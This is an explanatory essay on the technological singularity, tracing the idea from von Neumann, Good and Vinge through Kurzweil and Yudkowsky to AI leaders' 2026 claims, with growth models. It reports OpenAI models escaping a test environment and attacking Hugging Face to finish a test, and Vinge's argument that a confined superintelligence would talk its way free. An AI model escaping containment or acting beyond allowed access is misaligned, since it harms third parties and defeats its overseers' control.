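# The technological singularity and the charge that its believers are a cult

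## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technical progress becomes so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction or control. Most people who write about it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, because machines that do research better than people would speed up research, including research into better machines. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it popular. Since the 1990s, critics have called the people who expect a singularity a cult. Since 2023, people arguing over AI policy have also used the word "cult" to attack both those who fear advanced AI and those who want to build it quickly.

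In 2026 several technology leaders moved from predicting a singularity to saying it had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed in July. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that it had begun on 1 January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". According to *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential".

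It is hard to say whether these people agree, because "singularity" has no settled meaning. Stripe's founders conceded in their letter that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". When Altman made his remark, Fortune (2026) defined the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, defined it as the point at which the technology can improve itself. Kahn defined it as a turning point when AI drives change faster than people can keep up. The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) replied to Altman that the singularity had not arrived, since AI could not yet make itself smarter. Their reply addresses Zahn's definition, but the singularity could still have arrived under Kahn's.

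### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere, and often has no value. Suppose a quantity follows the formula 10/(10 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. It begins at 1, reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 about five weeks before the tenth year ends. At ten years the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. A quantity that grows exponentially is finite at every date. If it starts at 1 and doubles every year, it passes a thousand after ten years and a million after twenty. The blog essay *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* compares the two kinds of growth because Kurzweil's case rests on exponential growth, and an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

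Physicists use "singularity" for a breakdown in space and time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the most widely accepted criterion is the existence of paths through spacetime that end, so that an observer travelling along one could go no further after a finite time. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that a typical black hole has a singularity at its centre. Many physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there. A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary that light inside it cannot cross. The horizon is distinct from the singularity, and writers on technology have borrowed from both.

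Vinge (2005) explained in lecture slides that he borrowed the term "singularity" from both mathematics and physics. The mathematical sense is a loss of some regularity, which need not involve anything becoming infinite. The physical sense is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. His earlier essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), more dramatically described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Kurzweil (2006) wrote in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that his metaphor was the event horizon, past which it is difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to see. The best-known users of the word therefore mostly mean what a physicist would call a horizon.

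Some writers take the mathematics literally. The computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defined a singularity as infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time, but added that the laws of physics will probably prevent one. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sorted the literature into nine meanings and found that few people, if any, expect infinite progress. He complained that the name had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Their objection defeats the literal version but not the others, since a formula that runs to infinity can still describe growth well for years before growth meets a limit that the formula omits.

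### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI researcher who had co-founded an institute devoted to the singularity, offered the most useful division of views on it. He distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The first school is about accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology help produce further advances, so change speeds up, but people expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few did. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict roughly when an invention such as human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as the school's leading advocate.

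Vinge represents the "event horizon" view of the singularity. Human brains have produced all technology so far, and the core claim is that a world containing something smarter will differ from ours in kind. The strong version is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to foresee what it will do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, saying that you must play at its level to know where it will move. The strong claim goes too far even in chess, because a spectator who cannot guess any of the computer's moves can still predict that it will win.

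The third idea is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines improve themselves faster and faster by designing better machines. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. In Yudkowsky's strong version, which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process accelerates until it reaches a physical limit.

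Two terms name stages of that process. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The definition is imprecise. Windows Central reported that executives give the term a different meaning each time, and that Altman thinks the industry may have reached AGI without noticing. Superintelligence is a system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) required a superintelligence to exceed the cleverest human by at least as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse, while Hutter used the word for anything above human level.

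"Takeoff" usually means the passage from one stage to the other or, as Fortune (2025) put it, the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Vinge distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might still disagree afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours. The title of Altman's 2025 essay on the subject, "The Gentle Singularity", suggests a soft takeoff.

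Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another, while the strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human machines will not bend the curve, which contradicts the strong explosion claim, and that people can predict what happens after such machines arrive, which contradicts the strong horizon claim. Chalmers divided the meanings differently and treated the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity". One of Sandberg's nine meanings, the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow down, is nearly the reverse of the popular idea. He still thought most of the literature fell into Yudkowsky's three groups.

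### How each claim can hold without the others

Each year, a hypothetical country tests how well its machines can invent things, on a scale where the best human inventor scores 100.

In one possible history, machine intelligence never gets past 40. But human engineers build on each other's work, and chips, batteries and gene sequencers double in performance every two years, as forecasters predicted. Change accelerates, but because no machine is smarter than a person, there is no intelligence explosion and no horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted.

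In another scenario, the machines start at 40 and gain five points a year. They reach 100 after twelve years and keep improving at the same pace, because each gain depends on slow experiments that greater intelligence cannot speed up. The country now contains minds whose plans no citizen can anticipate, even though progress never accelerated. Sandberg called this pattern a linear takeover, in which machine ability rises in a straight line and passes human ability, which stays level.

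Now suppose that technology has advanced steadily for a century when a machine that scores 101 redesigns itself. It scores 150 a month later, 300 a month after that, and finally 1,000, the limit of its hardware. Its owners let it do nothing except prove theorems, so citizens can describe next year fairly well. It will have the same roads, the same government and many more theorems. The country has had an intelligence explosion without a long acceleration before it, and without a horizon except in mathematics.

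The last case is the most strained of the three, because it depends on the owners keeping their machine confined. Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement would fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. If he was right, an explosion would usually bring a horizon with it, but someone can accept the explosion without accepting his argument about confinement.

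The announcements of 2026 can be sorted the same way. Stripe's evidence, as Kahn reported it, was that new sign-ups rose 50 per cent in a year and the number of companies incorporating through its service more than doubled. Those figures support acceleration, as does OpenAI's release in October of 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open mathematical problems, which mathematicians may need months or years to digest. Axios reported Anthropic's statement that its AI system Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research. That claim bears directly on the intelligence explosion. Vinge would have cared most about whether the machines were smarter than people, because without superhuman minds, he wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

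### Dates, paradise and catastrophe

Of the strong claims, only the one about smooth curves yields a date. Kurzweil's date is 2045, which the philosopher Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, traced to the steady doubling of computing power. Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030 for the first greater-than-human intelligence, but he too based it largely on the trend in computer hardware, not on the idea of a horizon. Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion but gave no timetable more precise than "within centuries".

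The idea that the singularity would bring paradise rests on further assumptions. In his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil promised that people alive at the time would "live as long as we want", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter. He also expected people to merge with their machines. Neither follows from fast progress alone, because both also depend on what medicine and brain science turn out to allow and on who controls the results.

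Predicting catastrophe also requires an extra premise. Müller pointed out that the argument from superintelligence to danger assumes that a very intelligent system need not be benevolent, which philosophers in the tradition of Kant have disputed. Chalmers listed both the end of poverty and the end of the human race as possible results of the same event. Anyone who holds the strong horizon claim should predict neither, because on that view nobody can know whether the future will be good or bad.

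### Who the believers are

Two labels for outlooks recur. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed the limits of the human body and mind. A singularitarian was at first simply someone who expected a singularity; later the word came to mean someone who also works to bring it about safely. Critics often put several groups under one heading:

- Kurzweil's readers know the idea from his popular books, with their rising curves and promises of longer life.
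- Rationalists belong to the community that grew around the blog LessWrong and its interest in clear reasoning and AI risk.
- Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and their movement funds much AI safety work.
- AI company leaders, such as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, build and sell the technology in question.
- Doomers, a mostly hostile name, think that advanced AI may well destroy humanity.
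- Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible.

The list mixes communities, jobs and opinions, so one person can fit several of its categories. A rationalist may donate through effective altruism, work at an AI company and accept the label "doomer". Müller observed that writers who stress the benefits of superintelligence and those who stress its risks both sympathise with transhumanist ideas such as uploading a mind to a computer.

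### Expecting, welcoming and fearing

Expecting rapid change is a forecast, which events can prove wrong, and is separate from judging whether the change would be good or bad for people. Altman expects it and told his interviewer that it would be "hugely positive". Vinge expected it too, but he was afraid. He named human extinction as one possible outcome, and not necessarily the most frightening one, and admitted that he would rather contemplate these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. By 2005, he saw many reasons for hope if the change came slowly, in a soft takeoff, but very few if it came quickly, in a hard one.

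People can also fear a singularity without expecting it. Müller argued that the risk deserves discussion even if its probability is very low, because the stakes are high, and Chalmers said much the same of "even a small chance". A person's attitude can also change when their forecast does not. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to hasten superintelligence. Within months he began to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence, and he turned to the problem of making such a machine safe.

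The charge that believers are a cult tends to treat all these claims as one. In 2007 Yudkowsky was already complaining about a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the singularity, held by people who had picked up none of the three arguments and knew only that some nerds were expecting something enormous. He called this meaning "Apocalyptism" and gave these people's verdict as "geek religion". Measurements could show whether research is speeding up, but they would not settle whether the hope of living forever is wishful thinking, or whether a particular group treats its members badly. Altman, for example, could be right about the pace and still be wrong about the benefits.

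## Where did the idea come from?

The earliest text that writers on the singularity usually cite is an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on early electronic computers and the hydrogen bomb. His friend Stanisław Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote the long memoir for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". It seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

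Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!"*, a cultural history of the idea, found that its supporters generally credit von Neumann with it. Vinge wrote in 1993 that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but Ulam's page does not establish that he did. Ulam put some of von Neumann's remarks in quotation marks, but the next sentence, about the singularity, has no quotation marks and no date. Ulam also liked such metaphors. On the next page he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a term from the same branch of mathematics. But he also remembered von Neumann commenting on social events "with a mathematician's formulation", so the phrase could have come from either man.

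"Essential singularity" has an exact meaning in complex analysis. The formula 10/(10 − t) has a milder kind of singularity, called a pole, where the result grows without limit as t approaches 10. Near an essential singularity, a function comes as close as you like to every value, however small the region around the point. Taken strictly, then, the phrase suggests unpredictability more than infinite growth, but it was a remark in conversation and may not have been meant so precisely.

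Vinge thought that von Neumann had in mind "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a 2001 interview in which he explained the difference. Both men expected technology to make the future unknowable, but Vinge thought this would happen because technology would create something smarter than a human, while von Neumann attributed it to technological progress in general.

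### Von Neumann's own essay

Von Neumann's own published work supports Vinge's reading. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, written for the business magazine *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) described a crisis that he expected to grow until at least 1980. He argued that the industrial revolution had been fairly safe because it had room to spread. Faster machines and communications had mostly let people do the same things over a larger area, rather than in less time, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. That could go on only until the area was the whole Earth, and he thought that nuclear weapons had nearly brought it there.

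Von Neumann's examples were nuclear power, automation and control of the climate. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and he expected governments to be able to alter the climate deliberately within decades. He treated computers, the largest of which had up to 10,000 vacuum tubes, as useful equipment that would run factories and help with economic planning. According to Ulam, von Neumann was also working on a theory of automata and had become interested in the nervous system, so he could have made an argument about machine minds, but he did not include one in his account of the crisis.

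Vinge's later argument drops one of the essay's premises, that human reaction times set the pace of events. Under that premise, acceleration can only widen the effects of events. Once machines do the thinking, events can also happen faster.

Von Neumann also doubted that anyone could stop the process. The sciences were too intertwined for a government to ban only the dangerous parts, and a ban would have to hold worldwide even though any country that broke it would gain a military advantage. He concluded, "For progress there is no cure." But his predictions of disaster were not reliable. Ulam recalled that after the Second World War, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and it did not.

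### Good and the last invention

The idea of an intelligence explosion is easier to trace to one person, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and who later taught statistics in Virginia. Good (1959) stated the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, six years before the paper to which people usually date it. He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and then an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

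Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By this Good meant a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

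Good qualified that phrase with the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave this out, and Gizmodo and Krüger both end the quotation just before it. The condition is peculiar because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it, and a machine that badly needed controlling might give bad advice. In the same paragraph, Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction had made his point, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a critical blog post, quotes more of the paragraph.

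The paper's larger aim was a theory of the brain. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of human thought, so he adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of nerve cells work together as units. He guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He declined to guess about the machines that would follow: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is Vinge's idea of an unknowable future, applied only to engineering.

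Good was more hopeful than his later readers. In 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, he imagined that Soviet and American ultraintelligent machines might merge into a world government and keep the peace. Krüger quotes his slogan, "Oracles of the world unite!" Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". This is a fair criticism of the 1965 paragraph, but Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959.

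### Vinge gives it a name

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea in January 1983 in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He predicted in the *Omni* piece that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the resulting transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

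Vinge was concerned partly as a novelist. If technology had produced minds that no human could understand by the year 2200, a novelist could not describe that year. He observed that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. He worked on the problem in his own fiction, including three stories from 1984 to 1986 that the Long Now Foundation lists as the contents of *Across Realtime*.

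Vinge made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he read in March 1993 at a symposium in Ohio that NASA helped to sponsor. He named four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive. Engineers might build a computer that was "awake" and smarter than any person. A large computer network and its users might wake up as a single mind. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman themselves. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

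Almost all current argument is about the first of these. Vinge thought that networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, might be an easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and he believed the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

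Vernor Vinge expected a sharp break with the past by analogy with the rise of humans. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, and natural selection tests each solution by letting the animal live or die. People can imagine a course of action and reject it without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people about as far behind as people have left other animals. The analogy makes a great speed-up easy to picture, but it is a single precedent, and some problems can be solved only through experiments that faster thinking can't shorten.

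Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to one human insight. He considered the strong kind the better guide to what lay ahead, and found even its happiest version strange. A mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up like a tape loop, while one that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had been. He closed with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown our comprehension.

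Vinge's essay lists signs that he expected to see before the singularity. Automation would replace jobs at higher and higher levels until true technological unemployment arrived, as predicted. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He thought the delay had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Other artists would run into the problem that science-fiction writers already had. The singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

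None of these signs requires superhuman minds, since ordinary software can take jobs and spread ideas. The essay is stronger where Vinge says what he would expect to see if he were wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its complex design work. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", and the period would look like both a golden age and an end of progress. But he thought that if the singularity was possible, it would happen, because any country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. This reasoning was close to von Neumann's.

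In Wired's *Singular Visionary* (1995), Vinge said he had chosen the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Other writers were already using it differently. In a 1989 *Analog* story by Marc Stiegler, a character explains the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. This definition keeps accelerating change but omits superhuman minds. By 1994 a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* was describing enthusiasm for the singularity as an illness whose sufferers found microelectronics boring and genetic engineering obsolete.

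### The Extropians argue over the horizon

Some of Vinge's keenest readers were Extropians, transhumanists who had gathered around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s. Krüger traces their movement to California in the 1960s, where its influences included Timothy Leary, who campaigned for psychedelics, and Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Much of the Extropians' debate took place on an email list. They could be irreverent about the singularity. *Godling's Glossary*, which Krüger uses as an epigraph, defines it as "The Techno-Rapture" and a black hole in the Extropian worldview.

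In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the list to examine Vinge's claims closely. He had noticed that many people there expected enormous change but could not agree on what it would be or why they expected it. He thought the discussion was most likely to make progress if everyone kept to the views of Vinge, the man most associated with the word "singularity".

The programmer Hal Finney disputed the claim that nobody can understand what lies beyond the singularity. Its defenders often said that superhuman minds would be to us as we are to insects. Finney pointed out that insects predict people rather well in the ways that matter to insects. A butterfly rightly avoids large animals, because some of them would catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive alongside humans without understanding anything about them. People might likewise predict some simple things about far greater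 minds and miss everything else. This is a good reply to the strong version of the claim, but not a very comforting one, since avoiding large animals doesn't protect a butterfly when a farmer sprays the field.

Hanson himself objected to the link Vinge had drawn between faster processors and faster progress. Human progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, he argued, while the human brain ran at the same speed, and in the twentieth century computers had become vastly faster without much change in the rate of economic growth. Finney answered that computers still made up too little of the world's total thinking power, but would come to dominate it within a few decades. Hanson replied that the total would then double perhaps every two years, which might still be too slow for the scenario Vinge had described.

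Another member, Damien Sullivan, suggested that much of it had already happened. He considered companies and markets to be superhuman intelligences already, because companies build Boeing 747s even though no single person fully understands one. He thought direct links between brains would transform individual lives but change relatively little for companies and markets.

Vinge then reduced his position to two statements. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and it would bring advances that were qualitatively harder for people to understand than past ones. The second statement was much weaker than the "completely unknowable" of three years before. Among the possibilities, he ranked a very fast takeoff first and no singularity at all second, in which case programmers would have failed to manage the complexity of software. Hanson conceded defeat, with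 some irritation. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would follow once superhumans existed, and was not willing to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast.

### Kurzweil's books and the institutions

Krüger separates the transhumanists, who wanted to improve human beings, from four authors who from the mid-1980s expected machines to replace humans: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil. Krüger finds that these authors did not refer to the transhumanist movement until the early 2000s. Vinge had already connected the two groups in 1993, when his forecast cited Moravec's work on the steady growth of computing power.

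Kurzweil studied under Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and graduated in 1970. He started six technology companies and joined Google in 2012 as a director of engineering. His first book on AI, in 1990, was mainly a survey of the field, but in it he predicted that a computer would become conscious between 2020 and 2070. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected humans and machines to have merged by 2099. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he brought the merger forward to 2045.

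Kurzweil used the word "singularity" mainly in his later work, especially his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Like Moravec, he based his forecasts on past trends in computing, which readers could check, whereas Vinge had offered an analogy and a wide range of dates. He also wrote health guides with the physician Terry Grossman. One, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, links staying healthy now to the life extension he forecast. The science writer John Horgan debated these ideas with him in 2008. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* followed in 2024, and the newsletter Absolutely Agentic describes it as a forecast of how and when humans might merge with AI.

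While Kurzweil was finding a mass audience, a much smaller group was turning the idea into an organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in the Extropians' arguments of 1998 as a teenager, published his *Singularitarian Principles* in 1999. He called singularitarians "partisans" of the singularity and insisted on keeping it separate from religion. Krüger describes the young Yudkowsky as a messianic optimist and quotes his ambition to "save everyone, heal the planet, solve all the problems of the world". Yudkowsky was also unusual among transhumanists in believing that any godlike powers technology might bring had to be for everyone.

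Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose conferences, the Singularity Summits, did much to spread the debate. After he changed his mind about whether intelligence brings benevolence, the institute's purpose changed too. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They also wrote that later authors had called Good's explosion "the Singularity", citing Vinge and Kurzweil. This in effect merged the three ideas that Yudkowsky had carefully separated in 2007. The institute has since dropped "Singularity" from its name and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

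Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found in 2008, used the word differently. According to Krüger, it has no curriculum, qualifying degrees or research facilities, and mainly offers marketing and networking events for "disruptive" technology. Vinge gave a talk there on group minds in 2012. People who heard about the singularity around that time could therefore have encountered it as a danger to study, a business opportunity or a reason to be careful about their diet.

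### The word reaches the AI companies

Vinge expected the notion to become "a commonplace" as the event drew near. It has become one among the people who run AI companies, but that is weak evidence that he was right, because they have products to sell and investors to impress.

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." As evidence, Altman wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and that researchers could use it to do AI research faster. He admitted that this was different from a system rewriting its own code, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected other self-reinforcing loops to add to it, with profits from AI paying for more computing centres and robots eventually building more robots.

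For Vinge, the event horizon marked the limit of what anyone could foresee. Altman announced that humanity had crossed it, then described life beyond it. He wrote that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He said systems that could produce new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots that could do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. Progress, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". No point on a smooth exponential curve is special, so Altman was using Vinge's term but describing the singularity as Kurzweil did. This also makes the claim hard to test. If wonders quickly become routine, as Altman said they would, neither an ordinary-looking year nor a strange one is much evidence against the singularity.

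By July 2026 he was speaking more plainly. In podcast remarks that Zahn reported, he said that the moment he and his colleagues had once discussed over lunch, "in a very not-serious way", had come. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of material that would help them complete the test. Elon Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post that mentioned the attack.

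Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, about the claim. Jackson replied that besides escaping, the AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself. He said these models had been pursuing a task assigned by people, and OpenAI could still shut them down. His test is reasonable for loss of control, but Vinge's only requires the machine to be smarter than people.

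Demis Hassabis, who had just become chairman of Google DeepMind after running it day to day for sixteen years, was more cautious in a public conversation at MIT that December. According to Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, he repeated that humanity has reached the foothills of the singularity and added that AGI may be only a few years away. But he thought current systems were still inconsistent, failing on some basic questions, and still could not come up with a hypothesis as original as Riemann's about prime numbers. He expected AI to have at least ten times the effect of the industrial revolution, at ten times the speed.

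Three days later Altman seemed to have moved the event back into the future. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that he said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said that we were in it. He may have changed his definition, but it seems more likely that he was using the word loosely.

He had also come to share Vinge's worry. He said that as models become much smarter than people, it is hard to have a strong intuition about what they can do or how quickly. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well. Although he called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he wanted governments to limit how far AI could outpace human intelligence, so that people could "still understand and make good predictions about the future". He thought the limit need not last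 forever, "because I think people will get smarter". Vinge had considered the possibility of smarter people in 1993, and one of his first readers had warned him that it would create "a rather sinister elite".

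## What would have to be true for progress to run away?

Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers turned that step into an argument with numbered premises, so that a doubter could see exactly what there was to deny:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
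3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

He used "soon" to mean within decades. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. A nuclear war or an effective ban would not refute the argument, which is about what machines could do if nothing stopped them.

Chalmers supported premise 1 by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Premise 2 depends on whether people build the first human-level AI with a method they can easily improve. If they do, a smarter version should follow. Simulating a brain may not be such a method, since a perfect copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because researchers can improve the learning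 algorithm or run it for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so premise 2 looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. Chalmers also considered how the thesis might fail, using a case in which the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on. Machines would then keep improving, but none would ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first, so there would be no explosion.

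The thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if very intelligent systems are not especially good designers. Chalmers replied that the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, over enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it gives no evidence that any real system satisfies it. When Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper two years later, he expressed "a mild disappointment" that none had concentrated on this point.

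Chalmers also saw that "intelligence" has no natural unit, so an argument that works on one scale will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offered a version that avoids the word. If an ability, such as programming, helps its owner build systems with more of that ability, it may explode. Other abilities will also explode only if they are correlated with it. Chalmers thought such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

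### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The proportionality thesis concerns how much intelligence each generation gains, but not how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year, steady gains of 10 per cent produce ordinary exponential growth. For intelligence to reach infinity at a finite date, the generations must also get shorter.

Chalmers called this second process a speed explosion, and quoted a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics would stop the process somewhere, but Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are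 anywhere near the physical limits.

Two equations capture the difference. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size, dx/dt = kx. In hyperbolic growth, the rate is proportional to the square of its size:

dx/dt = kx², so x(t) = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t)

Here x₀ is the starting value, and x becomes infinite at t = 1/(k·x₀), when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.05 a year, both quantities begin by growing at 5 per cent a year. The exponential one takes about 92 years to grow a hundredfold, while the hyperbolic one takes 19.8 years and becomes infinite at year 20.

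Any power of x above 1, not just the square, gives infinity at a finite date, but a power of 1 or below does not. The table uses the same starting value and the same k throughout.

| Growth law | First doubling | Hundredfold rise | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = kx^0.5 | 16.6 years | 360 years | never |
| dx/dt = kx | 13.9 years | 92 years | never |
| dx/dt = kx^1.1 | 13.4 years | 74 years | year 200 |
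| dx/dt = kx² | 10 years | 19.8 years | year 20 |

The middle two rows would be hard to tell apart from the first doubling alone, although only one of them has a singularity. If the power is only slightly above 1, the singularity is so distant that something else would probably intervene first.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's best-known argument assumes the exponential growth shown in the table. His law of accelerating returns holds that people use the products of one stage of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up. Any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, but when one levels off, another takes over. Computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the overall curve kept rising. In 2001 Kurzweil extrapolated the trend and concluded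 that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

No date on an exponential curve stands out. In the table's example, x doubles every 13.9 years whether the observer starts in year 1 or year 500. The "knee" where the graph seems to turn sharply upwards moves whenever someone changes the scale of the vertical axis. Kurzweil sometimes argued that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. That curve is much steeper, but like an ordinary exponential, it is finite at every date.

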